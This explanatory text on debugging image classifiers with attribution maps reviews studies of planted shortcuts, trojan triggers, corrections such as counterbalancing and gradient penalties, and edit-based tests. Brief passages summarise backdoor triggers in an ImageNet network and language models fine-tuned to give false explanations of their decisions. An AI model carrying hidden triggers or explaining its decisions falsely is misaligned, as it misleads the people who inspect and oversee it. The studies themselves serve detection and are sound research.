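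If the detector depends on fine detail, smoothing the photographs should make it miss defects. Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that improves them but smooths away such detail. The detector then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

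### From a map to a tested cause

In these cases, the developer computes a map, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and intervenes to test it. For a single error, the developer should compute the map for the wrong class's logit minus the right class's. For a recurring error, the developer can compute such maps for all the affected images and look for what they share.

The hypothesis has to predict the result of an edit, and "the network relies on the background" is too vague to do that. In the constructed example, a better hypothesis is that this background favours the wrong class whatever animal is in front of it. Moving the animal to a different background should then correct the error, and putting other animals on the original background should raise the wrong class's score. If only the first prediction holds, the network may be responding to the combination of animal and background, which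 an attribution map can't show.

Editing photographs is a better test of whether a classifier uses an object as evidence than sorting existing photographs by whether they contain it. In the PASCAL photographs, both classifiers found horses more reliably when there was a hurdle in the picture. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, so its improvement may not come from the hurdle itself. Photographs with hurdles tend to show a horse jumping towards the camera, and the network may find that pose easy to recognise. Painting out the hurdle and leaving the horse would test whether the network relies on the hurdle or the pose.

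The edit also needs a control, such as a change of the same size elsewhere in the image or the same edit tested on a second model, as in the test of the source tag. Repeating the edit on many images shows how much of the error rate the edited feature accounts for. If the score barely changes, the developer should question both the hypothesis and the attribution method before changing the training data or retraining the network.

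## Experiments that plant a known fault and look for it

The horse tag and the padding are known because attribution maps revealed them. Such cases can't show how often maps miss a fault, since nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real model. Researchers therefore plant faults themselves. They might put every bird in the training set in front of the same sky, train a network on these pictures, and check whether its maps highlight the sky. Because they know what the fault is, they can count how often the maps miss it, and they can count false alarms by also training a network without the fault.

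Planting a fault tests an attribution method only if the network has learned the fault. A network trained on birds that all appear against the same sky may still recognise them by their beaks, and then a map that ignores the sky is correct. A careful experimenter therefore tests the network's behaviour first, for example by checking whether it classifies an empty sky as a bird.

### Four planted faults

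In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four faults: a misleading background, wrong training labels, erased weights, and inputs unlike those the network was trained on.

For the background fault, they pasted all the birds onto a sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate at telling sky from bamboo when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds. They used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare maps from 15 attribution methods for 190 pictures with two reference masks. The flat mask gives full weight to the background and none to the animal. The weighted mask multiplies the flat one by the method's own map of the same background without an animal.

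| Method | Flat mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Across all 15 methods, scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 on the weighted mask and from 0.06 to 0.70 on the flat one. The weighted-mask scores are less impressive than they look because that mask comes partly from the attributions it is supposed to check. A method can score well on it by giving the background much the same map with and without the animal, which even an edge detector would do. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of a picture, scores highest on the weighted mask and near the lowest on the flat one. Its maps are probably near zero at most pixels, and SSIM rates two mostly blank pictures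 as similar.

The flat mask gives better evidence. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, so their maps covered the background. But bamboo is full of edges, so a normal network's maps might cover it too.

To test label errors, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a person could hardly pick out the mislabelled pictures by looking at their maps. Some of this similarity may be appropriate. The network matched only 93.2% of its training labels. If that figure includes the flipped labels and most of the errors fell on them, the network had learned only about a third of the wrong labels, and it probably processed the other mislabelled pictures much as the correctly trained network did. It is also unclear what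 a map should highlight in a mislabelled picture, because the error is in the label and not in any part of the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues got better results by ranking the training pictures by self-influence, an estimate of how much training on a picture changes the network's error on that picture. In a trial with 50 mislabelled examples, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set. A search in random order would need about 50%.

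The maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods again barely changed when the randomisation test was repeated by erasing weights from the top layer down. This matters less for debugging, because a network with erased weights predicts so badly that the fault is obvious without a map.

To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers showed small pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The IG maps from the other networks had a similarity of 0.67 to 0.70 with those from the clothing network, but the rank correlation between their pixels was close to zero. As in the randomisation test, IG preserved the object's outline regardless of the network.

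### What 54 testers noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready for customers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

Participants firmly rejected the classifier with an erased top layer, the one trained on wrong labels, and a normal one shown breeds it hadn't been trained on. They usually cited the classifiers' wrong predictions as their reason, and rarely the attribution maps. The label fault was also much cruder than in the first experiment, because the researchers randomised all the training labels instead of flipping a tenth of them.

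The background fault was a better test of the maps. In training, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The test photographs used the same backgrounds, so the predictions were little help in detecting the fault. The table shows the average ratings.

| Map shown | Normal classifier | Classifier that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
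| IG | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the average rating that the testers were uncertain about this classifier, but ratings differed widely between attribution methods. Testers who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated it more than 1.5 points below the normal one, while those who saw IG maps rated it slightly above. Because every tester saw a map, the study can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the photographs, and a photograph of a beagle pasted into a canyon may look suspicious without any map.

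### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In the 2020 experiments, the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They used datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted three shortcuts, each marking a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, which the network sorted by bone age, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty, for example.

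The "spurious score" measures how strongly a network relies on a shortcut. It is the fraction of images that switch to the class marked by the shortcut when the shortcut is added, counting only images that the network did not already assign to that class. If 90 out of 100 switch, the score is 0.9. A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and every class.

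They then used SSIM for three comparisons:

- **Known shortcut.** They compared the spurious network's map of an image containing the shortcut with a mask that marks only the shortcut. A high score is good.
- **Unknown shortcut.** They compared the spurious and normal networks' maps of the same image without the shortcut. A high score is bad, because the spurious network's maps then look normal.
- **False alarm.** They compared the two networks' maps of the same image with the shortcut. A high score is bad, because the normal network then looks as suspicious as the spurious one.

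The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the three datasets. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high.

| Comparison | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, IG | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, IG | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
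| Unknown shortcut | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

The maps located a known tag reasonably well, with similar results for stripes. They did not locate the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A better map might not have helped much, because a viewer who sees a highlighted background can't tell whether the network is responding to the scenery or to the blur.

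### What a difference is worth without a clean network

Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores don't establish their conclusion that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. Except for guided backpropagation, the scores for the unknown tag are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on their own scale. The spurious network's maps therefore differed a good deal from the normal network's, even on images without a tag.

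The conclusion may still be right, because two normal networks that started training from different random weights may also produce quite different maps. The paper's tables don't compare normal networks with each other, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference between the faulty and normal networks' maps the tag caused.

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and compared 24 abnormal networks with them. For each image, the anomaly score was the average distance between the abnormal network's attribution map and the normal networks' maps, divided by the average distance between the normal networks' own maps. For example, if those distances are 0.36 and 0.30, the score is 1.2. A method detected a fault if the abnormal network's average score over 50 ordinary ImageNet images was higher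 than that of every normal network.

All the methods detected drastic changes that lowered a network's ordinary accuracy, such as training on very noisy images. The table shows how many of the subtler faults they detected.

| Planted fault | Networks | IG | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class number printed on 10% to 100% of training images | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden trigger that changes the prediction | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
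| Faces blurred in training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IG detected all four networks trained on images with printed numbers, even though the test images had no such numbers. A shortcut can therefore change the maps of images that don't contain it by more than maps usually vary between networks. The tag may have caused the low similarity in the 2022 study.

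An engineer with a single network could do little with this. She would need a set of clean networks with the same design and training, and if she had those, she could deploy one of them. Comparing her network with other available ones could mislead her, because a different architecture might also change the maps. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge that suitable reference networks often don't exist. A high anomaly score also shows only that a network is unusual, so she would still have to work out why.

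Without a reference for comparison, a person debugging a model has to notice something odd in the attribution map itself. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example where this is impossible. The researchers planted a patch in pictures of sheep, and the network learned to recognise sheep by it. When the network misclassified a picture without the patch, Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the patch wasn't there to highlight. The researchers' own method traces a prediction back to the training images that influenced it, and then to the pixels in those images. This method gave the patch more weight as the network relied on it more.

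If a shortcut always occupied the same place in the training pictures, an attribution map can highlight that place even when the shortcut is absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures of cars that all had a small white square in the top-left corner and pictures of cats that had none. On pictures without the square, Grad-CAM's peak still fell in that corner 92% of the time, and the gradient map's peak did so 56% of the time. An engineer who repeatedly saw highlights in an empty corner would have good reason to look through the training pictures.

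### Highlights on harmless features

Even when an engineer suspects that a network relies on a tag, a map that highlights the tag is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The 2022 study also measured how well the normal network's maps matched the mask for the tag. Each cell below gives the number for the network that relied on the tag, followed by the number for the normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
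|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| IG | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag better when the network did not rely on the tag. On the hand X-rays, IG separated the two networks more clearly, but an engineer who had only one of the networks would still not know what score to expect from a normal network.

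Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some with it on half of each, and some without it. Only the first group could use the watermark as a shortcut. These networks did rely on it, since their AUROC (the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

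Clark and colleagues then calculated how much attribution fell on the watermark's area relative to the whole image, using IG, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and two other methods. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while how the network was trained explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked images, much as an edge detector did. On images without a watermark, its usual position received about average attribution, so these methods did not reproduce the empty-corner effect.

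This is a reason not to treat a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues question the horse-tag result on these grounds, but Lapuschkin and colleagues had also cut the tag out of images and pasted it into others, so their diagnosis doesn't depend on the attribution map alone.

The watermark tests by Hinns and Martens seem to contradict Clark and colleagues' finding. In Hinns and Martens' zebra pictures, the watermark ranked high only when enough of the training images had contained one. Both studies used LRP, but Clark and colleagues made every attribution positive before averaging, whereas Hinns and Martens averaged over the whole part and then dropped the sign. If four watermark pixels have attributions of 3, −3, 2 and −2, the first procedure gives 2.5 and the second gives 0. A harmless watermark with sharp edges could well produce such a mixture, because its positive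 and negative attributions need not favour one class. The difference in averaging would then explain the conflicting results, but nobody has yet tested this on the same networks, and the studies also used different pictures and watermarks.

### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues followed their measurements with a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group that the networks might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed network for use, on the same scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

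| Shown with the predictions | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who knew about the possible signals and saw TCAV scores had a median below the midpoint. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as X-rays with tags. Because the user has to choose the concept, TCAV can test for a signal they already suspect but can't identify one they haven't thought of.

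SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating for the spurious network from 4 to 3 in both groups, without lowering it for the normal network. But a 3 means that the typical participant was undecided, which is not enough for a company that wants to stop a faulty medical network. Telling people about the signals did not lower the SmoothGrad rating any further, which is surprising if a map is good at confirming a suspicion.

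Attribution maps can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) revisits the prediction experiments by Colin and colleagues, one of which used a husky-and-wolf classifier with a deliberate bias. People who studied uninformative maps were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who saw no maps.

### Hidden triggers

Planted triggers, also called trojans or backdoors, are a more deliberate kind of fault. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an ImageNet network to respond to 12 of them. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network label the picture "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the whole picture or were ordinary objects such as forks. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would not have exposed the triggers.

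To test attribution methods, the researchers used only the triggers that were small patches, and made the task easy by supplying pictures that contained them. They computed attribution maps with 16 methods for 100 pictures on each of two networks, and correlated each map pixel by pixel with a mask of the patch. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. The gradient, LIME and three other methods beat it only modestly on average.

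The test measures a map's correlation with the full square, so a map with a few bright specks on the emoji would score low even though it would show a person where the trigger is. Occlusion maps suit this measure better because they consist of blobs much like the patch. Denain and Steinhardt interpreted an earlier version of the benchmark more favourably, as evidence that most methods roughly locate the trigger. In their own tests, anomaly scores based on attribution maps almost perfectly separated images with triggers from images without. However, that test required clean reference networks, and half of their triggers had been present in 30% to 50% of the training images, whereas Casper and colleagues planted each patch in only one image in 3,000.

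A more basic limitation is that an attribution map can only highlight what is in the image it explains, so it cannot reveal the emoji to a developer who has no picture containing it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that generate pictures to provoke a chosen output, and asked 1,000 people to use those pictures to identify the trigger from eight options. The best individual methods led people to the right answer less than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and none worked for the style triggers. This success is modest, but the methods had no pictures containing the triggers to start from.

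### Planted rules in language models

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) extended planted faults to transformers in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input listed ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned no explanations, and some learned to give confident explanations based on the wrong fields.

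An AI agent was shown ten inputs with a model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of one interpretability method, and had to predict further decisions. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation worked at least as well as any method that used its internals. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based attribution raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Three other popular tools, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, did not reliably help.

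This is a success with unknown faults, since the agent didn't know which fields mattered, but the inputs named all ten candidates. An engineer with an X-ray has no such list, and a blur or a scanner's noise pattern may not look like a separate feature. Most image studies also lack the comparison with simple questioning. Without it, a developer can't tell whether an attribution map added anything to what the predictions already showed.

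*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a method that removes image patches from the input instead of painting over them, then measures how far the influential patches lie outside a box around the object. The user doesn't need to suspect a particular feature. However, like other box tests, the score counts everything outside the box as suspect, and it would miss a shortcut on the object itself.

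### Why real datasets gave better results

In real datasets, maps have mostly exposed faults that are easier to find. The source tag on the horse photographs and the text on the COVID-19 X-rays were visible, confined to a small area, and present in the images the researchers examined. Maps also reveal planted tags with these properties. The harder planted faults, such as blur, wrong labels and missing classes, have no single location to highlight. Real networks probably have such faults too, but researchers who rely on maps would rarely find them, so the published cases make maps look more dependable than they are.

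Attribution maps can still reveal a fault that nobody suspected. Nobody suspected the padding on the aeroplane photographs, but it was in the images, and clustering the maps revealed it. The 2022 measure for unknown shortcuts covers only images without the shortcut, which is the worst case. A developer who has the training data can do better by computing maps for many training images of each class, explaining the output for that class, and looking for highlights that recur. Adebayo and colleagues likewise advise that a map can confirm a visible shortcut only if the image contains the shortcut and the map explains the class linked to it.

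When a developer suspects a particular artifact, the spurious score is a more direct test than another map. The developer adds the tag to images of other classes and counts how many predictions switch. This requires no attribution method, and a harmless watermark can't cause a false alarm just by having sharp edges. The same test works for blur, which the maps failed to locate. Someone still has to think of blurring the backgrounds, and is more likely to do so from knowing how the images were made than from looking at heatmaps.

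## Correcting a model after the fault is found

Suppose a developer adds a hospital's tag to X-rays and the predictions switch, confirming that the network relies on the tag. She now has to stop the network from using the tag while keeping what it has learned about bones. She can change the training data, penalise attributions on the tag during further training, or remove information about the tag from the network's internal representation.

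### Changing the data

The simplest correction is to remove every training image that contains the artifact and retrain. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) points out that this also discards the valid information in those images, which may be a serious loss if there are few of them. Painting over the artifact keeps the rest of the image, but if the painted patches appear in only one class, they can become a new shortcut. The researchers instead recommend counterbalancing, which means adding the artifact to images of the other classes until it no longer predicts the label.

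They tested this on handwritten digits by colouring 20% of the images of one digit. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate on test images with the same mixture of colours. When every test image had the colour, some networks' accuracy fell to about 10%, because they classified every image as the digit that had been coloured in training. They then continued training the networks with 20% of the images of every digit coloured. All the networks became nearly as accurate when every test image was coloured as they were on the ordinary mixture.

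*Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a similar correction for a network that associated a small patch with cars. About half of the correction images showed other objects with the patch added and their true labels kept, and the rest showed cars without the patch. Before correction, adding the patch to 9,000 test pictures of other objects changed 33.5% of the predictions. Afterwards it changed about 10.1%, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The patch changed 1.2% of predictions in a network that had never learned the shortcut, so the correction removed roughly 70% of the excess over that baseline.

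Counterbalancing is easy for a tag that the developer can paste into other images, but harder for a pose or a type of scenery. Collecting more images may not help. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations caused by poor sampling from those that exist in the world. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so even a random sample of photographs would contain that correlation.

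### Penalising attributions in forbidden regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the images alone and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Added up over the training images $x$, their loss is

$$L = -\sum_{x} \log p_c(x) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{x}\sum_{d} m_d(x)\, g_d(x)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

- The first term rewards right answers. $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the image's correct class $c$.
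- The second term penalises wrong reasons. $m_d(x)$ is 1 where someone has marked input value $d$ of the image as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. $g_d(x)$ is the gradient, with respect to that value, of the log probabilities of all the classes added together. The term therefore grows with the gradient at the marked pixels.
- The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small, as in much ordinary training.

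The loss doesn't reward large gradients in the relevant regions, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. If the validation images contain the same shortcut, the strength $\lambda_1$ that gives the best validation accuracy may leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size. If $\lambda_1$ is much too high, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

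One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The ordinary network got 55% of the test images right. A network trained with the penalty, with the squares marked as irrelevant, got 96% right, the same as that design achieved on digits without squares. This is good evidence that the penalty corrected the fault, because a network that still relied on the shades would have made many more mistakes.

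Someone has to mark the forbidden regions, though not necessarily in every image. Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny artificial images that it could classify by either of two rules. They needed about 1,000 marked examples, 5% of the dataset, to switch it from one rule to the other, but 50 were enough when every training batch included marked examples.

Pahde et al. tried to produce the masks automatically, by tracing a network's internal response to the artifact back to pixels. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to photographs of skin. After correction with automatic masks, a VGG-16 was 73% accurate on photographs with the circle, the same as with exact masks. A ResNet-50 was 43% accurate with automatic masks and 51% with exact ones. Masks can't isolate an artifact that affects the whole image, such as a change in brightness.

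### Projecting out an artifact's direction

Such an artifact may still leave a recognisable trace inside the network. A layer's activity for one image is a list of numbers $a$, which can be treated as a point in space. If the artifact shifts these points in a consistent direction $v$, with length 1, Anders and colleagues insert a step that undoes the shift:

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z.$$

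Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average activity for images without the artifact. The first part removes everything along $v$, and the second puts back the amount typical of a clean image. For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (4, 2)$. The activity along $v$ is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4$. If clean images average 1 along $v$, the step subtracts $3v$ and passes $(2.2, -0.4)$ to the next layer.

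To estimate $v$, Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the layer's activity for images with and without the artifact, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. Delzer and Bender explain that the images should usually come from a single class, because $v$ may otherwise also capture differences between classes. Each image needs only a label for whether the artifact is present, not a mask. The projection itself requires no retraining, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that such corrections are particularly useful when developers have limited access to the training data.

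The method assumes that valid features lie at right angles to $v$. Suppose the network represents a lesion by the direction $(1, 0)$, which overlaps with the $v$ above. Removing the part along $v$ leaves only 64% of the lesion's signal along $(1, 0)$. Pahde et al. call this loss collateral damage.

A direction estimated from example images can also be wrong if the images share another feature. In ImageNet, the pictures of stoles with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole. When Anders and colleagues removed the supposed "rounded corners" direction from a deep layer, the network's attributions decreased mainly on the stole and increased on the corners.

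Pahde et al. compared projection with two variants. One projects only when the artifact seems to be present. The other, RR-ClArC, trains the model further with a penalty on the gradient along $v$, adapted from Ross and colleagues. In the training set, 20% of the melanoma photographs had the black circle. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent on test photographs without the circle, then with the circle on every photograph.

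| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 25 | 87 / 28 | 81 / 27 |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 82 / 73 | 84 / 51 | 77 / 59 |
| Penalty along the direction | 82 / 64 | 86 / 76 | 81 / 31 |
| Projection | 42 / 58 | 82 / 59 | 81 / 30 |
| Projection only when needed | 84 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 81 / 30 |

The best correction depends on the network. Projection halved the VGG-16's accuracy on clean photographs, and applying it only when needed avoided nearly all of that damage. The directional penalty worked best on the ResNet-50 but hardly helped the transformer. It also worked well on the ResNet-50 for chest X-rays, where the planted artifact was extra brightness that no mask could mark. Accuracy on brightened X-rays rose from 44% to 79%, close to the 82% on clean ones. Pahde et al. suggest that projection often falls short because it removes an invalid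 strategy without letting the network learn a valid one.

### Remedies that use no attributions

A developer who knows which images contain the artifact can also correct the network without an attribution map. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) divides the training images by class and by whether they contain the artifact, then minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss. If 90 images in one group have an average loss of 0.1 and 10 in another have an average loss of 1.5, ordinary training minimises the overall average, which is only 0.24, while Group DRO minimises the second group's loss of 1.5.

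Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. This is fast, but it can only reweight features that the network already computes, and the smallest group limits the size of the set. If there are four groups and the smallest has five images, the set can have at most 20 images.

Delzer and Bender compared both methods with explanation-based corrections, using few images and very strong shortcuts. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates slightly altered images that change the network's prediction and adds them to the training set. It doesn't depend on attribution maps, so its success is better evidence for changing the data than for penalising attributions. The comparison may have disadvantaged Group DRO, because Delzer and Bender applied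 it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers typically use it from the start of training.

All the methods except counterfactual distillation needed group labels. The validation sets also contained very few images that broke the link between artifact and class, which made it hard to choose good settings. This problem affects penalties and projections as much as reweighting.

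### When the map improves but the model does not

An attribution map that no longer highlights the tag after a correction does not necessarily show that the model generalizes better. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that training with masks improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but the improvement did not correspond strongly to how far the attributions had moved towards the regions experts had marked.

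Pahde et al.'s results show a similar mismatch. The table compares measures of reliance on the artifact with how the network behaved when the artifact was added to test inputs from every class. The heart recordings are electrocardiograms with noise deliberately added to one part of the signal.

| Network and correction | Measure of reliance, before → after | Behaviour with the artifact, before → after |
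|---|---|---|
| Transformer, skin, penalty along the direction | Sensitivity along the direction: 1.47 → 0.00 | Accuracy: 27% → 31% |
| Transformer, digestive tract, penalty on marked pixels | Attribution on a planted timestamp: 21% → 12% | Accuracy: 42% → 54% |
| ResNet-50, skin, penalty on marked pixels | Attribution on the circle: 55% → 53% | Accuracy: 28% → 51% |
| Heart recordings, projection | TCAV score's distance from neutral: 0.06 → 0.10 | False alarms for the affected condition: 43% → 2% |

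In the first row, the penalty eliminated the sensitivity it was designed to reduce, yet the network still failed on most photographs with the circle. The attribution on the circle fell only from 16% to 14%, so in this case a map would have been a better warning than the sensitivity score. In the second row, the map improved substantially, but accuracy stayed far below the 92% on clean images. The last two rows show the opposite error, where behaviour improved greatly but the measures of reliance did not reflect it.

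A gradient penalty can clean up the map without repairing the model because it constrains only the slope at the training images. Suppose a tag of brightness $t$ adds $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - t)$ to a class score, the saturating function from the first section. At $t = 2$ the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero and a gradient map is blank over the tag, but removing the tag still lowers the score by 1. Images without the tag lie on the sloping part of the function, where the penalty could detect the model's reliance on the tag, but it isn't applied there if the masks mark only visible tags. Anders and colleagues warn that penalties in the loss carry no guarantee, since other researchers have altered networks to display arbitrary maps without changing their predictions.

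The developer should instead add the artifact to test images of every class and compare the predictions with those for the same images without it. She should also remove it from images that originally contained it. *Stable but Wrong* measures the share of predictions that change:

$$S = \Pr\left[f(x, \text{patch}) \neq f(x, \text{clean})\right].$$

A comparison with a network that never learned the shortcut shows how many changes to expect from the edit itself. Overall accuracy can be too coarse a measure. Before correction, the heart network was 94% accurate with noise in every recording and 96% without it, a difference too small to reveal the 43% false-alarm rate.

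To test the correction, the developer has to edit the image's pixels rather than the layer's activity. Anders and colleagues ran some of their tests by adding the estimated direction $v$ to the activity and then projecting it out. They acknowledge that passing such a test isn't sufficient, because both steps use the same estimate. If $v$ represents the blue stole instead of the rounded corners, the projection will pass the test, but the model will still rely on the corners.

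### Trading one shortcut for another

A network can pass the pixel test for one artifact and still rely on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others.

Correcting a model's reliance on one spurious feature can increase its reliance on another. Suppose a tag and a dark border always appear together in one class, and the network scores that class as $0.5 \times \text{tag} + 0.5 \times \text{border}$, where each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Training that favours small weights leads to this split rather than a weight of 1 on one feature, because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is less than $1^2$. If a penalty then forces the tag's weight to 0, the network can raise the border's weight to 1 and make exactly the same predictions on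 the training images, but its response to an image with only the border doubles. Counterbalancing the tag alone can have the same effect. Projection without retraining would leave the border's weight at 0.5, so the network would still rely on the border, but no more than before.

Ross and colleagues used this tendency deliberately on their tiny pictures. The network always learned a rule about the corner pixels first, and penalising the corners made it switch to a rule about the top row. Both rules were valid for these pictures, but the penalty doesn't ensure that a replacement rule will be valid. When they repeatedly penalised whatever the previous networks had relied on in the digit pictures, some of the later networks relied on the grey squares again.

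Pahde et al. therefore treat correction as a cycle and search the corrected network for shortcuts again. In the constructed example, the network would appear repaired when tested on new images with the tag added, but adding only the border would reveal the new dependence. If nobody has noticed the border, the first sign of this dependence may be lower accuracy on X-rays from a hospital that uses neither the tag nor the border.

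## Constructing failing inputs from misplaced attributions

If a model's attributions fall on features that shouldn't matter, or miss features that should, a developer can change those features and see whether the model fails. This can expose a hidden dependence without testing the model on another hospital's X-rays, even when the model makes no mistakes on its test set.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, turned this idea into a procedure for networks that answer questions:

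1. Use integrated gradients (IG) to attribute the network's answers to the words of many questions.
2. List the words that get more attribution than their meaning justifies, such as "in" or "how", and the kinds of words that get too little, such as nouns.
3. Edit the questions, either by adding overweighted words without changing the meaning or by replacing underweighted words that carry the meaning.
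4. Run the same network, without retraining, on the edited questions and measure what changes.

The procedure suits question answering because almost anyone can tell which words in a question matter and whether an edit changes the right answer, whereas few people could make the same judgments about a retinal scan.

The two kinds of edit test for opposite faults. Adding a harmless phrase tests for oversensitivity, where a network changes its answer although nothing important has changed. Attacks that alter pixels imperceptibly exploit the same fault. Replacing an important word tests for overstability, where a network keeps its answer despite a meaningful change to the input.

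### Deleting and replacing question words

Mudrakarta and colleagues started with a network that answers questions about photographs by choosing from the 3,000 most common answers in its training data. Its accuracy on the validation set was 61.1%, compared with 66.7% for the best network at the time. Their IG baseline kept the photograph but used an empty question, so the attributions divide the question's effect on the network's output among its words. They excluded questions that got the same answer when emptied, because there was no change in the answer to explain.

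One question was how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were, and the network correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had much attribution. The network still answered "very" when the researchers asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

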